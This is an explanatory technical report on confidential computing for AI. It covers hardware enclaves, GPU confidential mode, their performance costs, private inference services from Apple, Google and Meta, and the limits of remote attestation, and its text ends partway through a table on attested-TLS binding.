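# Hiding an AI System from the Machine That Runs It: Enclaves, Obfuscation and Checkable Outputs

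## Running a program on a machine its owner does not control

A program cannot, by default, be hidden from the computer that runs it. The processor has to read each instruction to carry it out, and whoever controls the processor, the memory and the operating system can usually read the instructions and the data they use. That person can also alter the program, copy it, stop it partway or restart it. This matters little to people who run their own software on their own machines, but it matters to a company that rents computers from a cloud provider and to an AI developer whose model runs in a customer's data centre.

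Such arrangements involve three parties. The owner has a program, a model or some data to protect. The host controls the machine that runs the program, including its operating system and possibly its hardware. The verifier is anyone who wants to check that an output came from the stated program. This is often the owner, but it can be an outsider.

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, distinguishes data in transit over a network, data at rest in storage and data in use. Encryption has long been common for the first two. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that a prompt to an AI model may be encrypted while it crosses the network and sits on disk, but it is readable in memory while the model processes it.

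### The purchasing agent

Researchers worked on this problem in the 1990s for mobile agents, programs that travel from one computer to another and do errands for the person who sent them. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle (2003) explain the appeal of these agents in *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?* A shopper who wanted the lowest price had to visit many sites and compare them by hand, and portable devices had slow, costly connections that were often down. An agent could do the shopping while its owner was offline.

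In *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems*, Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán (1998) looked for ways to protect agents from servers, while much of the security work of the time protected servers from hostile agents. One of their examples is an agent that carries the highest price its owner will pay.

Suppose a buyer wants a camera and will pay up to €500. She sends an agent to bargain on a seller's server, with that limit stored in its data. The seller would accept €420, but if he can read the limit, he will ask €499. The buyer is the owner and the seller is the host. Her bank is a verifier, because it will pay only on an order that the unaltered agent issued.

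Wilhelm and colleagues list several ways the seller can cheat. He can take the code apart, read the data, change either one, or experiment by feeding the agent invented offers, watching how it responds, resetting it to its initial state and trying again. Such experiments can reveal a secret he cannot read directly. Wilhelm and colleagues also point out that when the shopping program runs on the buyer's own computer, she takes for granted, for instance, that it runs correctly, that it runs only once, and that its clock is roughly right. She has no such assurance when it runs on the seller's server.

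Farmer, Guttman and Swarup (1996), in *Security for Mobile Agents*, described subtler frauds against an agent that visits two competing airlines in turn. The second airline could raise its rival's fares in the agent's memory, or move the agent's program counter (which marks the next instruction) to the branch that books with the second airline. The first airline, if it knows that its rival is cheaper, could change the number of seats wanted from two to 100. The agent would then fill the rival's plane, and later customers would have to book with the first airline. Farmer and his co-authors concluded that an agent should make its critical decisions on a neutral machine, which is sound advice but gives up much of the reason for sending the agent out.

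### What cryptography supplies

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can recover it. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Even a small change to the file gives a different string, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed that exact message.

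These tools protect the camera agent on its way to the seller and let the bank check who wrote it, but they do less once it arrives. A signature on code identifies the signer and reveals later tampering, as Wilhelm and colleagues note, but it does not show whether the signer deserves trust. Encryption has a more basic limit, because an ordinary processor cannot execute encrypted instructions. The machine needs the key to decrypt them, and the host controls the machine. Farmer and colleagues wrote of agents that carry keys, "Someone will peek." Their list of goals they thought unachievable on an untrusted host included usable keys, private code and data, correct execution, running to completion, and telling an agent apart from its clone.

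Researchers have proposed several ways to protect a program from the machine that runs it. Some cryptographers proposed having the host compute with an encrypted function, while Hohl (1998), in *Time Limited Blackbox Security*, sought protection that would last only for a limited time. Wilhelm and colleagues proposed a hardware solution for a buyer who sends a software agent to a seller's server. A sealed computer attached to the server generates a private key that even the computer's physical owner never learns, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. The buyer checks the certificate, encrypts her agent with the public key and sends it to the seller, who can only load it into the sealed computer.

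The three authors admitted that this moves the buyer's trust from the seller to the manufacturer, but they thought it a good trade. They expected perhaps several hundred manufacturers against several million operators, few enough for inspectors to watch. They also reasoned that a manufacturer with no connection to the device after the sale would gain nothing from weakening it. Claessens and colleagues judged such hardware too expensive for many uses. It has since become cheaper because processor makers now build a similar facility, called an enclave, into ordinary server chips. An enclave is a region of the computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. There are also fewer manufacturers now, a handful led by Intel, AMD and Arm. That makes inspection easier, but one manufacturer's mistake now exposes many owners at once.

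### Five properties

The buyer needs a more specific description than "secure". The Confidential Computing Consortium defines an enclave by three properties: outsiders cannot read the data in use, alter that data, or alter the code. An agent that acts over many steps and interacts with the outside world needs a somewhat different set of properties.

Secrecy of code and data means that the seller learns neither the €500 limit nor the bargaining method. The method must be secret too, because a seller who knows that the agent always opens at 60 per cent of its limit can work out the limit from an opening bid of €300. Enclaves do not hide code automatically, because the processor needs an unencrypted program to start from. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, the usual remedy is to start a small readable program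 that fetches the rest from encrypted storage.

Integrity of execution means that the agent does what its code prescribes. It turns down €501, and nobody has changed the limit to €5,000.

Freshness of state guarantees that the agent reads back the latest version of its data. Suppose the agent records on the seller's disk that it has bought the camera, and the seller later gives it the previous day's copy of the record, from before the purchase. The agent buys a second camera, since the old copy is genuine, with its encryption intact and any signature still valid. The Confidential Computing Consortium considers such rollback and replay attacks a grey area that some vendors cover and others do not. In *Confidential Computing*, Bertani compared the threat models of four commercial designs and found that AMD's SEV has replay protection, that the documentation for Intel's TDX and IBM's PEF does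 not mention it, and that protection in Arm's CCA depends on the implementation.

Authenticity of inputs concerns the information the agent receives from outside. The seller's server might falsely report that every rival charges €600, or that the buyer's deadline is an hour away when it is a week away. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* (Reshetova and Bilbao) includes such attacks in its threat model for virtual machines that run inside enclaves. The host sends a value that is well formed but chosen to do harm, such as a false time or predictable numbers where the program needs random ones. False inputs can make an agent overpay even if it keeps its secrets and runs exactly as written on up-to-date memory.

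Availability means that the agent runs, finishes and can send out its answer. None of the methods for sealing a program guarantees this, because the host supplies the electricity, processor time, memory and network connection, and cryptography cannot stop it from withholding them. Reshetova and Bilbao put denial of service by the host outside their threat model for this reason, and Bertani found it out of scope in all four designs. Sealing can even reduce availability. ANSSI observes that if the owner has an independent company hold the keys, an outage at that company, at the host, or on the line between them stops the whole system.

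An owner can run copies of the program on several hosts, which helps as long as they do not all fail or collude, though she must then keep the copies consistent. She cannot infer much when an agent stops responding, because a seller who shuts it down looks the same from outside as a seller whose server has crashed. The seller can also let the agent finish when it is about to buy but stop it when it is about to walk away. A sensible precaution is to limit what the owner loses if the agent is stopped. For example, if the bank pays only on a signed order, a buyer whose agent is stopped may not get the camera she wanted, but she loses no money.

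### Four kinds of host

How far the other properties hold depends on who the host is and what they can do. The Confidential Computing Consortium says that absolute security does not exist and aims to make attacks not "economically or logically viable", but an attack that isn't viable for a technician may be viable for a government.

The least dangerous host is a curious administrator who looks through disks, logs and memory snapshots but does not alter the software. He threatens the system's secrecy and little else, and encrypting memory protects against much of that threat.

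A malicious operating system is a much stronger threat. It controls when the agent runs and handles every network packet and every read from disk, so it can attack all five properties. The same is true of a malicious hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. ANSSI treats both as cases of a malicious administrator. It describes protection from an untrusted hypervisor as the core selling point of enclaves, but concludes that enclaves are not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises users who fear such an administrator to change provider or run their own hardware.

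Someone with physical access can also tap the wires between processor and memory, or try to extract keys from the chip. Authorities disagree about how much of this enclaves should withstand. In 2022 the Confidential Computing Consortium counted basic physical attacks as in scope, including monitoring those wires and reading data from chilled memory chips, but excluded long or invasive attacks, such as those using electron microscopes. ANSSI states that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets. The consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) acknowledges that the technology does not stop all physical attacks and relies partly on the physical security of the data centre.

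MITRE's public draft *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) notes that the cloud provider controls physical access while its operating system and hypervisor count as the adversary. A customer therefore relies on the provider's physical security without trusting its software. This is reasonable enough for a large provider, since an intruder or a rogue employee may well have an administrator's password but no way into the server hall. It makes no sense for the camera seller, whose server is in his own back room. Anyone who sends him an agent should assume that he can open the case.

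The most powerful attacker is a chip maker's accomplice, or a thief or government that has obtained the maker's keys. An enclave gives outsiders evidence that it is genuine by signing a report with a key rooted in the hardware. An attacker with a copy of that key can sign the same report for an agent that runs without an enclave's protection. Enclave designs assume that this does not happen. In a footnote, Wilhelm and colleagues treated bribery of the manufacturer as a matter for criminal investigators.

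### The same problem with AI

Travelling shopping agents never caught on as their advocates had predicted. The problem they posed returned when AI models became valuable and people began to tell them private things.

In one version the owner is an AI developer who wants to hide a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers mostly keep weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, but many customers want to process their data on their own premises. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes this as a three-way "Trust Dilemma" between the owner of the model, the owner of the data and whoever runs the infrastructure. NVIDIA proposes running the model in enclaves on the customer's site, so that the developer keeps sole control of the weights while the customer controls what goes in and where the output goes. Like the camera seller, the host owns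 the building, and the weights are worth far more than €80. Some of the tools are also at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company OPAQUE proposed such a standard in September 2026, but that its public demonstration ran on synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

When a user wants to hide prompts from the AI company, the company is the host. Apple, Google and Meta already run services built for this, according to the forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, which warns that users must still trust the hardware maker and others. OpenAI began testing "private inference" with a small group of customers in November 2026, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The product was in alpha and had no announced price.

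A provider that advertises enclaves may still fail to keep prompts private. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, recounts how the security researcher HD Moore sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets and waited to see whether anyone used the secrets. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs only enclave-based inference. Three firms are a small sample, and a prompt can leak before it reaches the enclave.

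In the last version of this problem, an AI agent holds its own keys, such as the key to a bank account. A host who copies that key can keep spending in the agent's name after the agent has stopped.

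## How hardware enclaves keep the machine's operator out

An enclave lets a processor use a model's weights or an agent's keys without exposing them to the host's operating system or administrators. On today's servers, the enclave usually holds a whole virtual computer with its own operating system, called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's design is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

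Suppose an AI developer (the owner) rents a server from a cloud provider (the host) to run a language model with secret weights. The server has a processor that supports TDX or SEV-SNP, along with an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that does most of the model's arithmetic.

### Launch

The provider's hypervisor still creates the virtual machine, gives it memory and copies in a starting image. The image holds an operating system and a small, readable program of the kind ANSSI describes, which will later fetch the model. As the image loads, the processor computes a hash of it, called the measurement. The provider can start an altered image, but its measurement will differ, so the developer will not send the key that decrypts the weights.

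The GPU starts in a similar way. A small security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the GPU's firmware. A firewall then blocks the rest of the server from most of the GPU's control registers and from a protected region of its memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) tested this firewall by reading about 4.2 million register positions on an H100, as a hostile host might. About 333,000 positions returned a value other than zero or an error with protection off, compared with 1,042 with it on. NVIDIA does not document these registers publicly, so outsiders cannot tell whether those 1,042 matter.

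### Access control and memory encryption

One of the two mechanisms that protect the virtual machine's memory is access control, a set of rules in the processor about which software may use which memory. It stops a hypervisor from accessing that memory and also protects data in the processor's caches, where it is unencrypted. It doesn't protect against a thief who removes the memory chips, because the thief doesn't go through the processor.

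To protect data from a thief, an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller scrambles each block on its way to the memory chips and unscrambles it on the way back. Each virtual machine has its own temporary key. Intel (2024) describes TDX as a combination of access control and a private key for each virtual machine.

Encryption alone does not stop tampering. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists four ways a hypervisor could tamper with AMD's earlier confidential virtual machines without knowing the key. It could swap one page of memory for another, put back an old page, make two addresses share one page, or overwrite a page with random bytes. SEV-SNP blocks these with a Reverse Map Table, which records the virtual machine that owns each physical page and the address where the page belongs. The processor checks the table, so the hypervisor can no longer write to the virtual machine's pages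 or move them undetected. The replay protection that Bertani credits to AMD relies on this access control, so it works against the hypervisor but not against someone who has attached a device to the memory wires.

### Unlocking the weights

The weights are still an encrypted file on the provider's disk. To unlock them, the virtual machine gets a signed report of its measurement from the processor and a matching report from the GPU, and sends both to the developer's key server. If the server accepts both reports, it sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine, so the provider cannot read the key as it crosses the provider's network. The small program then decrypts the weights into protected memory.

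Next the weights have to reach the GPU, which cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the two exchange data. While the system starts, NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared key, using a method that keeps the key secret even if the host reads every message. The driver encrypts a piece of the weights and puts it in a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU copies the piece, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into its protected region. Both sides also count the messages, so if the host resends an old one, the count is wrong and the GPU rejects it.

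Sending data through the bounce buffer is slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 gigabytes a second at best on a newer GPU, the B200. At that speed, a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each would take about a second and a half to load. This delay is tolerable because the weights then stay on the GPU. Intel and NVIDIA plan a direct encrypted connection that avoids the bounce buffer. Intel wrote in 2025 that its Xeon 6 processors supported this connection but that the surrounding software and devices were not ready, and Asad and Grunseid still could not use it in 2026.

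The weights are unencrypted once they are on the GPU. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, point out that the H100 does not encrypt its main memory, which sits in the same package as the chip. The firewall keeps software from reading this memory, and physical access is difficult because the package is hard to open without destroying it. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model excludes such physical probing.

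### Inference and storage

A user's prompt travels over an encrypted connection that also ends inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt, converts it to numbers and sends them through the bounce buffer along with commands for the GPU. The GPU computes on unencrypted data at its normal speed and returns each new piece of text by the same route. The virtual machine then encrypts the answer for the user. The provider sees encrypted traffic, though it can observe when messages pass and how long they are.

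To remember the conversation, the service has to write it to disk. The key that encrypted the virtual machine's memory disappears at shutdown, so stored data needs a key that lasts longer. Intel's older enclave design, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), provides one through a feature called sealing. The processor derives the key from a secret inside the chip and the identity of the enclave, so the same enclave can recover its data after a restart but other software cannot. *Scaling Intel SGX* explains that each processor has a different secret, so Intel had to find a workaround for servers with several processors.

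With TDX, Chrapek and colleagues warn, users must encrypt the virtual machine's disk themselves. The developer can keep the disk key on its key server and release it after checking the attestation reports, as it did with the key to the weights. Encryption prevents the provider from reading the stored conversation, but the provider can still give the virtual machine an older copy of the disk.

When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes the protected memory before the next customer can use it.

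### The integrity tree

Memory can go stale in the same way as a disk, and the first version of SGX had a defence against this that current servers lack. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) describes how such a scheme works. Each 64-byte block of memory has a 64-bit version number, which changes whenever the processor writes to the block. The processor encrypts the block's address together with its version number, and combines the result with the data:

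ciphertext = data XOR AES(address, version)

AES is the standard encryption method, and XOR combines two values bit by bit in a way the processor can undo by applying it again. Because the version number changes, writing the same data to the same place twice gives different ciphertexts. The processor also stores a check value computed from the ciphertext, the address and the version number, which lets it detect any alteration.

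An attacker could still restore an old block together with its old version number and check value. To prevent this, the processor hashes the version numbers in groups, then hashes those hashes, and so on, forming a tree with a single value at the top. It keeps the top value on the chip, where the attacker cannot change it. If the attacker restores an old version number, the processor detects it because the hashes no longer match the top value.

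The tree uses memory and slows access to it. With an eight-byte version number for each 64-byte block, the version numbers alone would fill 125 gigabytes on a server with a terabyte of protected data. The processor may also have to check several levels of the tree each time it fetches a block. *Security, Performance and Energy Trade-offs of Hardware-assisted Memory Protection Mechanisms* (2019) reports that SGX at that time had 128 MiB of protected memory, of which programs could use 93.5 MiB, and that integrity checks could slow random access tenfold. The seven-billion-weight model above would need more than 140 times the memory that programs could use.

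Intel therefore gave up the tree when it brought SGX to large servers. Sakkinen (2020) noted in draft documentation for the Linux kernel that the new memory encryption lost integrity and replay protection but allowed enclaves to have memory pools of variable size. TDX and AMD's SEV use the same kind of encryption, a form of AES called AES-XTS. It computes the ciphertext from the key, the address and the data, without a version number. The same data therefore gives different ciphertexts at different addresses, but always the same ciphertext at the same address.

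This allows two attacks. Suppose an agent keeps one block of memory that contains either "buy" or "wait". Someone who can watch the encrypted memory sees two ciphertexts alternate and, after seeing the agent buy once, knows which is which. That person can also copy the encrypted block while it contains "buy" and put it back later, and the processor will decrypt it without raising an error.

Intel (2026) describes a partial remedy, a mode that stores a 28-bit integrity value with each block. A random alteration would pass this check about once in 268 million attempts. But an attacker can still replay an old block with its old integrity value, because the two still match. Intel's white paper on TDX states that the design helps resist several physical attacks, including reading chilled memory chips and modifying or relocating data on the memory wires, but that it does not defend against physical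 replay.

Researchers have tried to restore the old protection with acceptable overhead. *SecScale* (2024) proposes letting the processor use data first and verify it slightly later, with many small structures in place of one tree. *Secure Scattered Memory* reports replay protection with 10 per cent overhead over AES-XTS. The commercial designs compared below use neither method. Their makers' choice to drop the old protection suits a cloud provider's guarded server hall better than a customer's premises.

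### The main platforms

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares the platforms that an AI agent might run on. SGX has the narrowest boundary, enclosing only selected parts of one program. TDX and SEV-SNP enclose a whole virtual machine, so existing software can run unchanged, but the owner must trust everything inside, including the operating system. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) also protects virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. NVIDIA's design requires an enclave on the main processor, which it extends to the GPU.

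| Platform | What it isolates | What the owner must trust | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Selected parts of a program | Intel's processor and the code inside the enclave, often with a small supporting operating system | Shutdown by the host, physical replay on current servers, GPUs |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Intel's processor and firmware, the guest operating system and its services | Shutdown by the host, physical replay, disk encryption |
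| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | AMD's processor and firmware, the guest operating system and its services | Shutdown by the host, tampering through the memory wires |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine (realm) | The chip maker's processor and firmware, the guest operating system and its services | Shutdown by the host, and replay unless the chip maker adds protection |
| NVIDIA GPU confidential computing | A GPU's protected memory and the work it does there | NVIDIA's GPU and firmware, plus the confidential virtual machine that controls it | Shutdown by the host, elaborate physical attacks, and on the H100 encryption of GPU memory |

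On 9 October 2026 Intel announced that its Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last with SGX. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the company will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and focus on TDX. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets the decision as an adaptation to the cloud and an implicit admission that AMD made the better choice for hosting companies.

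Chrapek and colleagues had found TDX considerably easier to use than SGX, especially for complex workloads, so the decision suits most people who run AI models. It hurts owners who want to protect a small piece of code, such as one that holds an agent's signing key, without trusting an entire operating system. In 2024 Intel described TDX's signed reports as building on SGX, so later processors will need another way to produce them.

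A large model needs several GPUs, and on NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, data passes between them unencrypted over NVLink connections. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts those connections for up to eight GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues say that Blackwell encrypts the GPU's main memory as well, though NVIDIA's white paper is clear only about the connections. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack of its newer Rubin GPUs.

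### What it costs in speed

Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third. Part of this variation comes from batch size, the number of requests a machine processes together. Some benchmarks fix the batch size, while others set the number of requests and let the software form the batches.

| Study | Model | Hardware | Load | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
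| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama2 | Intel processor with SGX | Batch of 6 for throughput, 1 for delay | 4.8–6.2% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama2 | Intel processor with TDX | Batch of 6 for throughput, 1 for delay | 5.5–10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama2 7B | One H100 | Various batch sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | One H100 with TDX | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
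| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | One H100 with TDX | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, standard software | One B200 with TDX | 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | One B200 with TDX | 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | Eight B200s with TDX | 32 requests at once | About 3% |

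The figures for Mistral and Qwen3-30B come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The paper reports the losses as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides them by the slower, confidential speed, while the table divides by the normal speed, as the other studies do. The wait for an answer to begin was also 22 per cent longer with Mistral and 28 per cent longer with Qwen3-30B.

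Asad and Grunseid trace the delay to the commands sent to the GPU. The GPU's arithmetic is as fast as before, but each command has to cross an encrypted channel and takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. They ran Qwen3.5-9B with a batch of eight on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Each step produced one token (a word or part of a word) per request and involved about 185 commands, so the encrypted channel added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a single bundle removes most of the delay. In a synthetic test, bundling cut the confidential run from 2.41 times the normal duration to 1.04 times.

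The loss with Qwen3-8B had a related cause. Serving software normally copies each new token back from the GPU while the GPU begins the next step. In confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid removed the wait by moving the copying to a separate worker.

Software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, encryption reduced throughput by 14.4 per cent for 256-token answers. For 2,048-token answers, the loss was about 1 per cent in the same series and about 3 per cent in repeated runs. The loss is smaller for longer answers because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt, so the delay is spread over more output. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss to 1.5 per cent and still gave 94 per cent of the throughput. Training involves more traffic between GPUs, and typically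 took 11 to 13 per cent longer with encryption.

These low figures are plausible, since the paper traces each slowdown to its source, but the people reporting them have a stake in the result. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, reports up to 98 per cent of normal speed. Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla Anonym, suggest that operators with a single H100 reserve 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity and then test their own workload. They found that Qwen3-30B reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 without it, a difference that a test under light load would miss.

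Small models do not always need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that for Llama2 7B with small batches, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as an Intel processor with TDX. The difference disappeared at a batch size of 128. The processor's advantage also shrinks when a model needs more than one processor. On two processors, the performance loss under TDX rose to between 12 and 24 per cent, and SGX became up to 230 per cent slower, mainly because it placed data badly between them.

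### Private inference services

In the rented-server example, the developer needed protection from the cloud provider. With the services that Apple, Google and Meta offer to the public, the company is the host, and the user needs protection from it.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. An iPhone encrypts a request so that only particular servers can read it, all running software that appears in a public log. Apple says that the servers keep no personal data after they answer and that its staff cannot log in and look at the data. The design protects the user from Apple's administrators and from intruders, but not from Apple as a manufacturer, because Apple designs the chips and writes the software.

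Google's Private AI Compute, announced in 2025, runs its Gemini models on AI chips that Google designed. Google says even its own engineers cannot see the data. Here too, users have to trust the company's hardware instead of its staff.

Meta's Private Processing, also from 2025, lets WhatsApp users have an AI model summarise their messages, which WhatsApp otherwise encrypts from one user's phone to another's. Meta runs the model in confidential virtual machines with GPUs in confidential mode, and sends requests through another company's relay to hide users' identities from its servers. This is meant to protect users from Meta and WhatsApp. Meta buys the processors and GPUs from other companies, so its own staff do not hold the keys used to authenticate the hardware.

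In 2025 work, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs considered how to keep prompts from whoever operates the service and the model's weights from anyone who breaks into the servers. In their design, the user and the developer rely on the same enclave, and each has to be satisfied that the program inside will not reveal their secrets to the other.

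## What remote attestation proves

The user and the developer who share an enclave cannot look inside it, so both rely on remote attestation. The processor signs a report on the program it has started, and anyone who receives the report can check the signature. The AI developer who rents a server uses the same method. Its key server checks the report and releases the key to the encrypted weights only if the report passes.

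### The exchange

Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe the steps for Cocos AI, their system for running AI work in confidential virtual machines:

1. The verifier sends the enclave a challenge of 64 random bytes.
2. The program in the enclave creates a new key pair and computes SHA3-512(public key ‖ challenge), a hash of the public key followed by the challenge.
3. The processor puts this hash in a field called the report data, adds the measurement and its firmware version, and signs the whole report.
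4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates behind it. On an AMD server, AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the key of the individual chip.
5. The verifier recomputes the hash, and compares the measurement and firmware version with the values it has decided to accept.
6. If everything matches, the verifier sends its secrets over an encrypted connection.

The challenge stops the host from answering with a report made before it altered the software. This works only if the host cannot predict the challenge. Keylime, an attestation tool for servers, used the same challenge every time. According to Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*, someone with administrator rights on a monitored machine could collect valid reports and present them later.

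The report includes the public key so that the verifier knows whose connection it is accepting. A verifier can leave the checking to an outside service, which it then has to trust as well.

### Where the expected value comes from

A matching measurement shows that the enclave started with a particular set of bytes, but not what those bytes do. As Forough and colleagues write, a report is only as useful as the verifier's ability to interpret the code's identity.

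The developer with the rented server built the image, so it can compute the hash itself. It is harder for someone who sends prompts to an AI company's private inference service to know which hash to trust. If the company merely publishes a hash and says it is correct, a match shows only that the company is running the image it chose.

The user needs to connect the hash to readable source code. Publishing the source isn't enough, because two people who compile the same source usually get different files. Compilers and packaging tools record the date, local folder names and the order in which they found the files, and different versions of a library give different results. A reproducible build removes these differences. It fixes the version of every tool and library, sets all dates to a constant and sorts the files. Anyone can then rebuild the program, compute the measurement and compare it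 with the one in the report. For a confidential virtual machine, they also need the launch settings, such as the number of virtual processors on AMD's design.

Few users will compile an operating system to check an enclave's measurement, but a transparency log lets the rest benefit from the checks of those who do. The log is a public list that the company can add entries to but can't delete them from. The company adds the hash of each release, and the user's device sends data only to enclaves whose measurements are on the list. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses such a log.

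The log operator hashes the entries in pairs to build a tree like the one in early SGX, and signs the top value. To prove that a release is among a million entries, the operator sends about 20 hashes, which the user's device uses to recompute the signed value. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's. A company can therefore no longer give one user a special version of the program without leaving a public record of it.

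The log does not stop a company from publishing a malicious release, so someone still has to inspect the releases. The log's operator could also show different lists to different people, unless those people or independent witnesses compare the signed values. If the source code is secret, researchers can only reverse-engineer the binary. If everyone uses the same compromised compiler, a reproducible build will not expose the back door it inserts, because everyone will get the same file.

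Maintaining the list of accepted values also takes a lot of work. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* points out that any update to a component changes the value that covers it. A fleet with three firmware versions, two bootloaders and four kernels can have 24 valid combinations. Verifiers also make mistakes in the comparison. In August 2026, Edgeless Systems disclosed a flaw in Contrast, its product for running software in confidential virtual machines. The policies Contrast generated did not detect every substituted software image. Cocos AI disclosed the same month that its verifier could accept an AMD report with empty report data, which defeats the purpose of the challenge.

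### What a valid report leaves open

If the verifier makes no mistakes and independent reviewers have rebuilt the program, the report proves that a genuine processor with known firmware started that program. It doesn't prove that the program is free of bugs. An attacker who takes over the program through a flaw in its code does not change the measurement, because the processor computed it at launch. Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues (2025) describe attestation as a check on a workload's initial state. A later report can cover changes made after launch only if something in the enclave measures them.

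An AI model's weights are usually loaded after launch, so the measurement covers the small program that fetches them but not the weights themselves. A report therefore identifies the model only if that program also checks the weights against a known hash. Even then, the verifier knows which model is running but not how it will behave. A hash cannot show whether a model will obey instructions hidden in a web page, or whether an attested safety filter catches what it should. The buyer of the camera can confirm that the seller's server is running her agent, but not that the agent will negotiate well.

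The report certifies what code is running but not where, a further limitation that *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) calls a blind spot. An Intel processor in Google's server hall and an identical one in the camera seller's back room can produce equally valid reports. Location matters because someone who can open the machine's case may be able to extract the signing key and forge reports.

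### Genuine reports on the wrong connection

*Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) summarised research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The brief conflates two papers that describe different attacks. Both papers concern attested TLS, which combines attestation with the protocol that encrypts most web traffic.

An ordinary TLS connection begins with a handshake in which the client sends a random value and a number g^x, and the server answers with g^y. Each side keeps its exponent secret. Both can compute the shared secret g^xy, but an eavesdropper who sees only the two messages cannot. The server then sends a certificate and signs the handshake, which proves its identity. In the designs that Sardar studied, the server also sends its attestation report during this handshake.

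*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines designs from Intel and from a draft internet standard in which the attestation report replaces the usual certificate. The client checks the software but not which server it has reached. An attacker who controls the network can therefore divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in an enclave, including one the attacker has already broken into. One compromised enclave anywhere could endanger every connection that accepts its reports. Using an ordinary certificate alongside the report would narrow the choice of machines, though a host that holds the certificate's key could still divert traffic among its own machines.

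The second paper concerns relay attacks, in which the report comes from the right machine but the connection ends somewhere else. Suppose the host intercepts a challenge from the developer's key server, passes it to the real enclave and sends back the enclave's genuine report. If the report data contains only the challenge, nothing in the report identifies where the connection ends, so the key server accepts the report and sends the key to the weights to the host.

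*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) had already warned of relay attacks and tried to prevent them by tying the report to the server's key. With that change, a host attempting a relay also needs the enclave's private key to sign the handshake. A host that has stolen the key can choose its own y, sign the handshake and attach the genuine report, and all the client's checks will succeed.

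*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection. The "early exporter" in the table is a value that both sides compute from the client's opening message.

| What the report data contains | Where it is in use |
|---|---|
| The random value in the client's opening message | Meta's Private Processing, in its original design |
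| A separate challenge for attestation | – |
| The early exporter | – |
| The server's public key | – |
| The challenge and the early exporter | – |
| The challenge and the public key | Contrast, Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, sample code from the Confidential Computing Consortium, Meta's revised design |
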